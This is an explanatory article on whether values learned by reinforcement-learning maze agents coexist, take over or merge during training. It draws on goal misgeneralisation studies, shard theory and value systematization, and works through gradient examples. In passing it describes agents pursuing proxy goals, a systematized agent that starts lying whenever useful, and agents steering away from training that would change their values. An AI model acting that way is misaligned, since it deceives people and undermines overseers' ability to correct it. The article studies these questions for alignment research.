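# How to test whether values learned by reinforcement coexist or merge during training

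## Reinforcement learning, contextual values and the question at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and after each action a scoring rule returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

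Agents trained this way often act as if they had goals. In a maze it has never seen, an agent may well head for the kind of object it was rewarded for reaching during training. Researchers use "goal" and "value" here to mean only a disposition to steer towards some target, which implies nothing about feelings. It is less clear what agents learn when different things are rewarded in different settings. They may finish training with several values, each active in its own setting, or with a single value that guides their behaviour in all of them.

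An invented maze game illustrates the problem. Each red room contains a coin, each blue room contains a key, and the agent earns a point for reaching either object. No training room contains both. The agent is never told these rules. It sees a picture of the room, moves, and sometimes scores.

### Playing and scoring

An episode is one attempt at a room, and it ends when the agent reaches the object or runs out of time. A level is the layout for that attempt, including the positions of the walls, the object and the agent's start. A generator usually produces thousands of levels so that the agent can't rely on memorised routes. The agent's policy gives a probability for each possible move, based on what the agent currently sees.

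Real experiments look much like the invented game. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes where each cell had a one-in-five chance of being a wall. Agents received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal object, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. Episodes also ended after 200 steps. Training increases the return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of +1 ten steps away adds about 0.6 to the return.

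### How a reward changes the agent

An agent's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, written θ. In the family of training methods known as policy gradients, each move contributes a small change to them:

change in θ = α × A × ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here s is what the agent saw, a is the move it made, and π(a | s) is the probability its policy gave to that move. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in which to change the weights so that the same move becomes more likely when the agent sees the same picture again. The step size α is a small number that sets how far to change them. The advantage A estimates how much better things went after the move than expected from that position. The expectation comes from the critic, a second output of the system that estimates the return still to come. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman,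 Wolski and colleagues, 2017) averages the product of advantage and gradient over a batch of moves before changing any weights.

Suppose the policy gives each of four moves a score and turns the scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting larger shares, and all four moves start at 25 per cent. In a red room the agent steps right, and the coin is closer than the critic's estimate implied, so the advantage is +0.8. If the step size is 0.1 and the four scores are the only weights, the score for "right" rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.06, and each of the others falls by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.02. The probability of stepping right rises from 25 to about 26.5 per cent. An advantage of −0.8 would have moved the scores by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced and Brown and Young used, reuses each batch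 for several such updates and removes the incentive to push a move's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, above or below its old value.

The formula contains only a picture, a move and a measure of how well things turned out, with no reference to coins or keys. If the agent stepped right because some part of the network responds to coins, the update strengthens that part. But the step might equally have come from a part that responds to any small bright object, or from one that responds to coins only against a red floor. All of these parts would have favoured the same move, and a positive advantage strengthens each to the extent that it contributed. Reward therefore selects among behaviours but leaves much undetermined about what produces them.

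### From a picture to a move

The policy in these experiments is a convolutional neural network, a kind of program suited to images. Brown and Young's small network takes a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a window of 8 by 8 pixels across the picture, four pixels at a time. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by a set of weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero. Because the weights are the same at every position, a pattern that triggers a strong response in one corner of the maze also does so in the others.

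One full sweep with one set of weights produces a 31 by 31 grid of numbers. The grid is called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. The first layer has 32 sets of weights, so it produces 32 channels. Two more layers each do the same to the previous layer's channels, ending with 64 channels of 12 by 12, or 9,216 activations. Another layer reduces these to 512 numbers, from which the network computes four scores that become the probabilities of moving up, down, left or right. The network has about 4.8 million weights in total.

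The maze-solving network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) works on the same principle as Brown and Young's but is deeper. It has 15 convolutional layers instead of three, though fewer weights in total, about 3.5 million. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations each, or 32,768 activations for every picture. Since each channel roughly preserves the spatial arrangement of the maze, a researcher can lay it over the picture and see whether its high values fall on an object.

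Once an agent is trained, its weights stay fixed while it plays, but its activations change with every picture it sees. During training, the weights change too. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one moment, so a series of checkpoints makes it possible to test the agent at different stages of training.

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference this makes. An agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster the more of them remain. The researchers measured how strongly the agent pursued trees when few or many were left, at various points in training. Early on, it had become good at chopping and kept going even with one to three trees standing, which wiped out the trees in most copies of the environment. Much later, it rarely chopped unless seven or more trees stood. Someone who tested only the last version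 would have seen an agent that conserved trees and had no reason to suspect that it had earlier behaved differently.

Each training run also has a random seed. Changing the seed changes the initial weights and, usually, the sequence of levels and moves. Without repeated runs that differ only in seed, it is hard to know whether a result is due to the training set-up or to chance. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single seed, and suggest that the symmetries among their many training sequences can serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. This is reasonable for trends across all the agents, but less so for any one agent.

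### When training cannot tell two goals apart

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. In one experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner of the maze during training, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere could show which goal the agent had learned. Goal misgeneralisation differs from plain incompetence. When Shah and colleagues flipped the image an agent saw upside down, the agent got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from the effect of a badly written reward, since the reward in these cases was correct throughout.

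Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the condition exactly. Call the rewarded goal the true goal and its rival the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing when every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

best policies for the proxy ⊆ best policies for the true goal

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal. Training on other levels gives no signal against pursuing the proxy perfectly, however long it lasts. Distinguishing levels can give that signal, but they may be too rare to matter. If returns range from 0 to 1 and one level in a hundred is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly on every level loses at most 0.01 of the true return on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could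 therefore end with that policy.

This result shows what can happen. Whether it does happen depends, as Shah and colleagues note, on the network's built-in biases and on chance, including the random initial weights. Chance may matter less than the biases, since Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across several seeds in each of their experiments. Rare levels can also affect what a network learns. In a platform game where the coin normally sat at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

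Another of Shah and colleagues' examples comes closer to values that depend on context. In a small grid world, agents received a reward of +1 for collecting an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster. Shields gave no reward, but a shielded agent destroyed any monster that hit it. The best strategy was therefore to collect shields while monsters were around and apples once the monsters were gone. One agent trained only on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always present. That experience fit two rules about equally well, one that always prefers shields and one that prefers them when there are monsters. In test episodes of 200 steps, the monsters often died out early, and the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though its behavior fell somewhere between the two rules. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which had seen the world without monsters, behaved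 almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. So training can leave open both which target an agent pursues and in which situations the agent pursues it.

### Two values or one?

In the coins and keys example, the agent scores almost perfectly in rooms of both colours after long training. Does it hold two values or one?

An agent trained to seek coins in red rooms and keys in blue rooms might hold two contextual values. A contextual value is a learned disposition to pursue a target in some situations and not in others. Here, red rooms would activate coin-seeking and blue rooms would activate key-seeking. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme of the same name, calls these values "shards" and predicts that reinforcement builds many of them. Alternatively, the agent could hold a single value, such as "go to the small object on the floor", that doesn't depend on the colour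 of the room. Under the value systematization hypothesis, narrow values give way to broader ones like this as training goes on. An agent of either kind would earn the same reward in every training room, so training scores can't show which kind it is.

New levels help test whether values coexist or merge. In a conflict level, the agent finds a coin and a key together and can go to only one of them first. If it picks the coin against a red floor and the key against a blue one, colour clearly matters to its choice. If it picks the coin every time, the result is ambiguous, because there may be two values, with the coin's the stronger, or one value that coins happen to fit better. Shah and colleagues define an agent's goal purely by what its behaviour achieves, and state that the network need not represent the goal internally. That definition is enough to establish goal misgeneralisation but not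 to count values, because two networks can make the same choices through different internal processes. A single late test can also miss a value that existed for half of training and then disappeared.

Brown and Young have run something close to the behavioural half of this. They trained 108 agents to seek one object, or one object and then another, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The agents had not been trained to choose between two objects, yet their choices were fairly orderly. One score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more popular object in the remaining pairs about 90 per cent of the time. Values from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even where the second goal had none of the valued features. That counts against the idea that an agent simply pursues whatever it was last rewarded for. But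 the two goals came one after the other, and the mazes had no equivalent of the red and blue floors, so the results do not show whether an agent with two simultaneous rewards would keep its values apart.

The answer matters most when the agent meets something unfamiliar. Mini and colleagues, who found several context-dependent goals in their finished maze network, argue that understanding a system's goals makes its behaviour in new contexts easier to predict. Suppose the coin-and-key agent enters a green room containing a gem, an object it has never seen. If it has one broad value for small objects, it will probably fetch the gem. If it has a coin value tied to red floors and a key value tied to blue ones, perhaps neither activates and it wanders. The two cases also call for different repairs. If the designers decide that keys are harmful and train the agent to leave them alone, coin-seeking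 could survive intact if the values are separate, but the same training might damage it if the agent has one broad value. Making the agent more capable does not remove the need to know which case applies. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that when the part of a system that evaluates outcomes is biased, improving the part that predicts them can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

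## Four possible outcomes and how they differ in testable terms

The coin-and-key agent could finish training in more ways than "two values" or "one value", and a simple formula makes the possibilities easier to state. Suppose the agent has several values, numbered 1, 2 and so on, and each adds something to its preference for an action a in a situation s:

preference(s, a) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) × wᵢ × qᵢ(s, a)

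The gate gᵢ(s) measures how active value i is in situation s, from 0 to 1. The strength wᵢ is the value's weight when fully active. The factor qᵢ(s, a) measures how well action a serves the value's target, also from 0 to 1, for instance by bringing the agent closer to a coin. Without these fixed ranges, doubling a strength and halving its gate would describe the same agent.

For example, an agent in a red room might choose between stepping left towards a coin and stepping right towards a key. Both values have strength 2. The red floor opens the coin gate fully, to 1, and the key gate only to 0.1. The preference for stepping left is then 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, and the preference for stepping right is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. If each move's probability is proportional to e raised to its preference, the agent steps towards the coin about 86 per cent of the time. On a blue floor, with the gates reversed, it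 steps towards the key just as often.

A trained network may not break down into terms like these. The formula is only a way to state hypotheses, but it is precise enough to specify how the gates, strengths and targets would change during training under each of four outcomes.

### Coexistence, takeover, merging and shared coding

Under coexistence, two or more contextual values persist through training, and a researcher can remove any one without removing the others. Each value's strength levels off above zero, and its target does not change. Each gate stays selective but need not depend on the floor's colour. Since the two objects never appear together in training, an agent that heads for whichever object it sees scores as well as one that also checks the floor.

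Under takeover, one value's influence on behaviour keeps growing while the others lose theirs. Its strength rises, or its gate opens in situations where other values used to guide the agent, and the other strengths shrink towards zero. The targets don't have to change. For example, an agent whose coin value has taken over still pursues coins and nothing broader.

Merging replaces several values with one broader value that covers their old targets and extends to new ones. The coin term and the key term become a single term with a gate that is open everywhere and a target such as "small object on the floor".

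In shared coding, the same network units represent different targets at different activation levels. A channel might take values around 3 when the agent is heading for a coin and around 8 when it is heading for a key. The gates, strengths, targets and agent's behaviour all look exactly as they do under coexistence, but silencing the channel would impair the agent's pursuit of both objects.

Two values can coexist with unequal strengths, which is easy to mistake for a takeover by the stronger one. Suppose the coin value has strength 6 and a gate of 0.8 on blue floors, while the key value has strength 2 and a gate of 1. In a blue conflict level, the preferences are 4.8 for the coin and 2 for the key, and the agent steps towards the coin about 94 per cent of the time. Yet the key value still guides the agent in a blue room with only a key, where it has no competition. Removing the coin value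 would also show that the key value remains, because the agent would start to choose keys in the conflict level.

A complete takeover would be easier to notice. An agent that no longer valued keys would wander in blue rooms and lose reward, and further updates would tend to restore key-seeking. Takeover is therefore more plausible where the agent can earn reward without the weaker value, as in levels that always offer both objects, or where it can influence which situations it encounters.

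### Why shard theorists expect several values

The case for coexistence comes mainly from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first set out as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research institute where Turner was then a postdoc, illustrates the idea with friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, their brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. Over time this produces a value for friendship that applies in certain contexts.

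*Shard Theory* illustrates the mechanism with a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar triggers a built-in reward circuit. That circuit is too crude to identify what caused the success, so it might credit whatever brain activity differed from a moment earlier. The credited computations become more likely to run again, but only when the cues that trigger them are present. For example, a computation that responds to a bright red disc in the middle of the visual field will run the next time a red lollipop comes into view. Because credit is assigned so imprecisely, many different proxies for the rewarded event gain some influence over behaviour.

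This reasoning suggests that the coin-and-key agent learns two values, because reward reinforces coin-seeking only when the agent is in a red room looking at a coin, and key-seeking only when it is in a blue room looking at a key. The overview contrasts this with the views that training instils a single proxy for reward, chosen more or less at random, and that the agent always pursues reward itself.

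Turner made a more specific prediction in a comment on *Unpacking Shard Theory as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*. He imagined an agent that always starts on the left of a maze whose red exit is somewhere in the right half. He expected training to produce one part that favours going right and another that favours going to red things. The agent would go right when it saw nothing red and approach red squares when it saw them, competently in both cases. He contrasted this with an agent that runs a single search for the exit in every context.

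But shard theory does not imply that all these values last. The overview predicts that larger shards, those capable of something like planning, will work around simpler ones that conflict with them, and that an agent will avoid experiences that would strengthen a value most of its other values oppose. One of its examples is a person who turns down a top law school because the environment would feed an egotistical streak they dislike. Such avoidance can lead to takeover, but only in agents with some control over their future training. A maze agent whose rooms come from a generator has no such control.

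According to the overview, an agent with perfect negotiation between its shards would behave much like one that maximises a single blended utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. With less negotiation, the agent might switch back and forth, like a drinker who carefully avoids bars until something reminds them of alcohol.

So a shard theorist could accommodate several of the four outcomes, depending on the agent's abilities and the stage of training, which makes the theory hard to refute as a whole. In the same comment, Turner conceded that it did not yet make precise predictions, and *Unpacking Shard Theory* describes the work so far as mostly developing a language in which to state a theory later. Experiments on small maze agents can test the claim that reinforcement builds separate, context-bound dispositions, but they reveal much less about what happens once an agent's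 values are sophisticated enough to bargain.

### Why values might become broader, or narrower

Richard Ngo expects more consolidation. His *Value systematization* (2023) defines systematization as an agent learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. That goal covers many of their original intuitions and settles cases where those intuitions conflict or don't apply.

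Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values and goals. Simplicity can favor a single broad value because it can be more compact than a list of narrow ones. He suggests several sources for each pressure in neural networks, including training's known bias towards simple solutions for the first and the small size of each weight update for the second. An agent may accept a broad value that clashes with some of what it used to pursue if simplicity dominates, but it keeps its old values if conservatism does.

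How simple a value is depends on what the agent already represents. Ngo argues that values have an advantage if they are simple to express in the concepts the agent uses to predict the world. If the maze network already has units that respond to any small object, a merged value could easily build on them. A network that detects coins and keys by unrelated features would have to construct the shared category first, so keeping two values might be simpler. Ngo also notes that pursuing a simple value can require more complicated strategies, so it is unclear how much simpler the agent becomes overall.

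He also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values become more specific. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources in general, and all further training takes place where money is the only resource. A value for acquiring money would earn just as much reward as the broader one. If it is also simpler, the broader value may disappear. In the maze game, an agent that values small objects in general could end up valuing only coins after long training in rooms that contain nothing else. In the formula, the target narrows, while the gate and strength can stay the same.

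The two processes can combine. Ngo imagines an agent with several values, all but one of which fit under a broader value. Once those merge, the leftover value accounts for a disproportionate share of the remaining complexity, so dropping it becomes an easy simplification. For example, if the maze agent had also learned to hug the left wall because that once helped, coin-seeking and key-seeking might merge while the wall habit disappeared. A researcher who tracked only the wall habit and either coin-seeking or key-seeking could easily mistake this for a takeover.

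Ngo is broadly sympathetic to shard theory but thinks discussions of it miss how far systematization could change an agent's motives. Some shards might form a coalition that leaves others with almost no power. For example, a person who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it is useful. Ngo accepts that the idea is speculative. He also warns against relying too much on human morality as a guide, because people feel little urge to systematize their tastes in food and AI systems may systematize less than people do.

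### Doubts about both accounts

A commenter on *Value systematization* questioned why an agent would replace its values with a simpler one. If an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and W neatly summarises all three, the agent has no evident reason to start caring about W instead. At most, it can use W as a shortcut for quick planning and check it against X, Y and Z from time to time. W would replace the original values only if the agent had a drive to systematise strong enough to overpower its other values, and training is not guaranteed to create one.

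Ngo replied that narrow values are often poorly defined where they conflict, and that a capable agent would plausibly have ways of finding and correcting the parts of its thinking that don't make sense. The commenter answered that an agent can add up its values and act on the larger total. The formula at the start of this section does this, so it always yields a choice in a conflict level without a broader value. Another participant pointed out that an agent can also resolve a conflict with an exception, so that one rule applies in some situations and another in others. Skilled chess players seem to learn this way, with rules that become more finely graded over time. A maze agent that did the same would develop sharper gates, whereas merging requires them to become less sharp.

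The commenter allowed that a value could be removed if the others always outweigh it, since this would save some computation without changing any decision. Removing it could turn lopsided coexistence into a takeover, but only if the weaker value never affects the agent's choice. The coin-and-key game doesn't meet this condition, because the weaker value determines the choice every time the agent enters a room with only a key.

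Much of this exchange concerns agents that can think about their own values, which a small maze network presumably cannot do. The commenter doubted that training algorithms alone would cause systematization, whereas Ngo thought they might. If two values merged in a maze network, that would be evidence for Ngo's view, since the network is very unlikely to have merged them by reasoning. If they stayed separate, that would be evidence against merging through weight updates in networks of that kind, but a more capable system might still merge its values by reflecting on them.

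Critics of shard theory have objected that an agent's strongest values may not survive reflection, because the outcome depends heavily on how the agent resolves its internal conflicts. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet the unease could prevail once they think it through. *Shard Theory* partly concedes this, saying that when shards settle on a common rule, the rule's implications outside their usual contexts are undetermined. A value's being strongest at one checkpoint therefore doesn't show that it will be the one left at the end.

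### One utility function can imitate many values

A more basic difficulty is that an agent with two gated values can also be described as having one utility function. For any situation and action, the sum in the formula is a single number, which we can call U(s, a). This function takes the colour of the floor as an input, and scores coins highly on red and keys highly on blue. The agent's choices are identical under both descriptions because U is the same sum.

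Any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function. If whatever an agent does in each situation scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the agent maximises its score perfectly. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. The researcher Rohin Shah has argued that consistent choices don't make an agent goal-directed, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any observed history fits a utility function that ranks that history above all others. So no experiment could refute the claim that an agent has one utility function, and the claim is compatible with the agent having several values.

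Inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, faces a related problem that does have a remedy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated two reasons why the task is hard. The first is that some reward functions differ only in representation. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which behaviour is best, so no experiment can tell the versions apart, and the difference doesn't matter. Amin and Singh also put in this class the function that rewards everything equally, since it makes all behaviour optimal. The second is that other reward functions really do differ, but the environment studied so far happens not to reveal it. Observing the agent in further environments can reveal these differences.

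The method treats each observation as a set of inequalities that the reward function must satisfy. Each new environment adds inequalities, and only the functions that satisfy all of them remain. If the experimenter can design the environments freely, the number of experiments needed to recover the reward function, apart from differences in representation, grows only logarithmically.

The same approach works for coins and keys. Let C and K be the worth of a coin and a key to the agent, with a subscript for the floor color. Training rooms show only that C_red and K_blue are above zero. A conflict level with both objects equally far away shows whether C exceeds K on that floor color, and a lone coin on a blue floor shows whether C_blue is above zero. Varying the distances can also measure how much more one object is worth than the other. If the agent discounts by 0.95 per step and is indifferent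 between a key and a coin five steps further away, the coin is worth about 1.29 keys, ignoring any per-step penalty.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) recommends describing the ambiguity that remains under given assumptions, rather than following the common practice of adding assumptions until one answer is left. That approach seems sensible here too. Amin and Singh assume an agent that behaves optimally for one fixed reward in every environment, but trained networks often don't behave that way in unfamiliar rooms. Even with an ideal agent, the reward would be four numbers, perhaps 1 for coins on red and keys on blue, and 0 for coins on blue and keys on red. From those numbers we could rule out a value for small objects in general, but we couldn't tell whether the network computes them with two separable parts or one.

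### What removal and new combinations add

Silencing parts of the network can settle that remaining question. Suppose a researcher silences one part and the agent's success in red rooms falls from 95 to 20 per cent, while its success in blue rooms falls from 95 to 93. The cross-effect, meaning the damage to the other pursuit, is two percentage points. If silencing a different part disrupts key-seeking and leaves coin-seeking almost intact, the network has two values in the sense used here. Someone could still describe its behaviour with a single utility function, but they would have to add that the function has two parts that each work without the other, so the disagreement would be about words.

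The cross-effect will rarely be exactly zero. *Shard Theory* allows shards to share feature detectors, and any two values in a maze depend on the same ability to get around walls. Silencing a part that handles navigation would damage both pursuits and could look like merging, so the researcher also has to check that the agent can still navigate. Shared coding can also produce a large cross-effect. The researcher has to use behaviour to distinguish it from merging, since an agent with shared coding still treats coins and keys as different targets.

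New combinations, like the earlier example of a gem in a green room, help distinguish the rival hypotheses because each predicts different behaviour. A utility function fitted to past behaviour predicts nothing about a green room unless its form is fixed in advance, whereas "go to small gold objects anywhere" predicts that the agent will approach such objects there too. If coins and keys are both gold and the new object is a gold star, a merged value would lead the agent to the star, but two contextual values might do the same in red and blue rooms if each relies partly on the object's colour. The green room is the better test if floor colour controls the gates. If the agent has contextual values, removing the coin-related part should also end its pursuit of the star in red rooms but not in blue ones.

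Withdrawing the reward for keys also tests how the values change with further training. If the values have merged, coin-seeking should fall along with key-seeking. With longer training, however, coin-seeking may recover as the merged value narrows to coins, as in Ngo's concretization. The agent would then look much like one that had held separate values all along, so the timing of the measurements matters. These predictions are less certain than those about removal.

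The predictions below follow from the definitions and are not experimental results. They assume that the gates depend on floor colour under coexistence and shared coding, and that the coin value is the one that grows in a takeover.

| Outcome | Conflict level with a coin and a key | Gold star, a new object | Silencing the part tied to coins | Ending the reward for keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | The choice follows the floor: coin on red, key on blue | The agent may fetch it on red or blue, but shows little interest on green | Coin-seeking collapses and key-seeking survives | Key-seeking fades and coin-seeking stays |
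| Takeover | The agent picks the coin on both floors, more reliably as training goes on | The agent fetches it on any floor, as far as it resembles a coin | Coin-seeking collapses and no key-seeking appears in its place | Little changes, because keys already had little effect |
| Merging | The agent takes whichever object is nearer, on any floor | The agent fetches it on every floor, including green | Both pursuits collapse | Both pursuits weaken at first, and coin-seeking may then recover as the value narrows |
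| Shared coding | The choice follows the floor, as under coexistence | As under coexistence | Both pursuits collapse | Key-seeking fades, perhaps with a temporary disturbance to coin-seeking |

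## How reward updates can favour one goal or sustain several

When a model earns a reward for picking up a coin in a red room, the update can change any weight that contributed to the move, including weights that also affect what the model does in blue rooms. Training on one target can therefore make the model better or worse at pursuing another. A model with three weights shows how this works.

### A worked example with three weights

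Suppose every room now contains both a coin and a key, and the episode ends when the agent picks one up. Only the coin earns a point in red rooms, and only the key does in blue rooms. The policy has a weight t₁ that acts only in red rooms, a weight t₂ that acts only in blue rooms, and a shared weight s that favours coins over keys everywhere. (In earlier formulas, s stood for the situation.) The log-odds of the correct choice, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other choice, are

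red rooms: t₁ + s

blue rooms: t₂ − s

The shared weight has a minus sign in blue rooms because favouring coins is a mistake there.

Let p be the agent's chance of choosing correctly. A correct choice gets a reward of 1 and raises the log-odds of choosing correctly in proportion to 1 − p. A wrong choice gets no reward and, in the simplest version of the method, leaves the log-odds unchanged. The average increase per episode is therefore p × (1 − p), or 0.25 when p is 0.5. Most methods also subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the critic's estimate of the return, which makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average.

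Now let 80 per cent of rooms be red and 20 per cent blue, with all three weights starting at zero, so that p is 0.5 in both. The expected gradients are

t₁: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20

t₂: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

s: 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15

Per unit of step size, the log-odds of success rise by 0.35 in red rooms (0.20 + 0.15) and fall by 0.10 in blue rooms (0.05 − 0.15). The agent gets worse at choosing keys in blue rooms, even though every key it picks up there earns a point.

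This decline doesn't last. As the agent becomes reliable in red rooms, p(1 − p) shrinks there, and so does the pull of red rooms on the shared weight. Blue rooms start to improve once p(1 − p) in red rooms falls below half its value in blue rooms, which happens when success in red rooms passes roughly 0.85. Following the expected gradients with a step size of 0.1 gives these approximate values:

| Updates | Success in red rooms | Success in blue rooms | Shared weight s |
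|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70 | 86% | 41% | 0.7 |
| 180 | 94% | 50% | 0.9 |
| 750 | 98% | 90% | 0.6 |

The agent eventually learns to choose by room colour, but after 70 updates coin-seeking seems to be taking over. At that point, the agent picks the coin 86 per cent of the time in red rooms and 59 per cent of the time in blue ones, and both figures have risen since training began. The rewards stay the same throughout training, so a takeover seen at one checkpoint may be temporary. Several checkpoints would give the same false impression if they all came from the first 70 updates.

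The shared weight also affects what the agent does in unfamiliar rooms. In a green room, where neither t₁ nor t₂ acts, the log-odds of picking the coin equal s. The agent would choose the coin there about 71 per cent of the time after 180 updates, but only about 63 per cent after 750. Its general preference for coins grows at first, then partly declines as the weights tied to colour account for more of its choices.

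If success is equal in both colours, the blue log-odds fall at first only when red rooms are more than twice as common as blue ones. With 60 per cent red rooms and 40 per cent blue, the blue log-odds rise from the first update, but only a quarter as fast as the red log-odds.

### Why a neglected goal recovers slowly

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analysed the same kind of model with equally frequent contexts and showed that an imbalance in early success is enough to hold back learning in one context. Suppose the agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time in red rooms and 5 per cent in blue ones. Then p(1 − p) is 0.16 for red and 0.0475 for blue. The red value is more than twice the blue one, so success in blue rooms falls. They call this a winner-take-all region. If success starts close to zero in both contexts, and every ratio between them is in a certain sense equally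 likely, the chance of starting in such a region is over 50 per cent.

The factor p(1 − p) also explains the slow recovery. An agent that chooses keys 1 per cent of the time in blue rooms rarely receives the reward that would make it choose them more often. Its average push is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an agent that chooses keys 50 per cent of the time.

Supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct answer for every example, has no such feedback. The push is proportional to 1 − p, so at 1 per cent success it is about 0.99, a hundred times stronger than under reinforcement. The shared weight can still cause a decline. With the same 80 and 20 per cent split, the three-weight model's success in blue rooms falls to about 46 per cent, but it is back at 50 per cent after roughly 55 updates, compared with 180 under reinforcement.

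Schaul and colleagues use the term ray interference for the combination of conflicting updates to shared weights and learning from the agent's own choices. This combination produces plateaus, long stretches in which overall performance barely improves. When the success rates in the two contexts add up to 1, overall success improves at a speed of 2p²(1 − p)², where p is the success rate in one of them. That speed is 0.125 when both rates are 50 per cent, but about 0.0002 when they are 99 and 1 per cent. In simulations that started with low success, about a fifth of runs slowed to 0.00001 or less. The plateaus largely disappeared when the researchers gave each context its own weights, or when the agent chose its actions at random during training.

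In this model, the state with perfect success in one context and none in the other is a saddle point. Learning stops there, but any small improvement in the weaker context moves the agent away from it. The only stable end point is perfect success in both. Reinforcement therefore can't make one context's takeover permanent, though it can make the takeover last longer than any practical training run. With eight competing contexts, agents typically learned several early and the rest one at a time, and each plateau took exponentially longer to leave than the one before.

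An agent in a real environment may face stronger feedback, because its actions often affect which situations it meets. Schaul and colleagues expect agents to spend more time where they already earn reward, and warn that training schedules based on recent progress would add to the imbalance. A maze generator that draws rooms at random avoids both problems. Making 10 per cent of actions random also helps, because even an agent that never chooses keys will then sometimes pick one up.

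Plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning, and common engineering improvements may prevent them. Averaging learning curves over many runs also tends to hide them. One agent may learn the coin target first and another the key target, each with a long pause before learning the second, while the average shows performance on both improving smoothly together. Only the individual curves would show one target temporarily dominating learning.

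### Two targets that earn the same reward in the same room

Individual updates can also change the policy when both targets are equally rewarded. Suppose a room contains a coin and a key, each worth one point. The expected return is 1 however often the agent picks the coin, so the expected gradient is zero. If the agent picks the coin with probability p and there is no baseline, picking the coin raises its log-odds by the step size times 1 − p, and picking the key lowers them by the step size times p. These changes cancel on average but need not cancel in a single run.

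Each time the agent picks an object, it becomes slightly more likely to pick that object again. With a step size of 0.1 and one episode per update, a typical run would favour one object by about three to one after 1,000 updates. The imbalance tends to keep growing, but more slowly, until the policy picks the same object almost every time. The policy can return to picking both, but it rarely does because it hardly ever tries the other object.

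Repeating the training with different seeds can separate this drift from a real bias. Drift would lead about half the runs to coins and half to keys. If all ten of ten runs ended up with coins, drift would be an unlikely explanation, because ten runs that were each equally likely to favour either goal would all agree only about once in 500 times.

A perfect baseline removes the push towards one object. The baseline predicts a return of 1 and the agent gets 1 whichever object it picks, so the advantage is zero and the weights don't change. But a baseline doesn't reverse earlier drift. A critic usually starts out inaccurate, so the policy may drift early in training and then stay where it is once the critic's estimates are good.

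An entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that rewards unpredictable choices, pulls the policy back towards an even split. If the agent picks one object with probability p, the pull is proportional to the log-odds of that choice times p(1 − p). This product is about 0.22 when p is 80 per cent but only 0.05 when p is 99 per cent, so the bonus is better at preventing the agent from committing to one object than at undoing that commitment.

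Coins and keys probably rarely give exactly equal returns in a maze. If coins tend to lie one step closer than keys, discounting makes their return about 5 per cent higher, and the expected gradient favours coins in every run. A baseline cannot remove this advantage, because it reflects a real difference in return. Nothing in these rooms restores key-seeking, so a takeover is more likely to last here than in the red and blue rooms.

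### When contexts share a pathway

The shared weight caused problems in the worked example because updates from the two colours pushed it in opposite directions. If the coin were the right choice in both, the blue log-odds would be t₂ + s, and the expected gradient for s would be 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The shared weight would then change faster than either of the other weights. The log-odds of success in blue rooms would rise by 0.30 per unit of step size, and five sixths of that increase would come from s.

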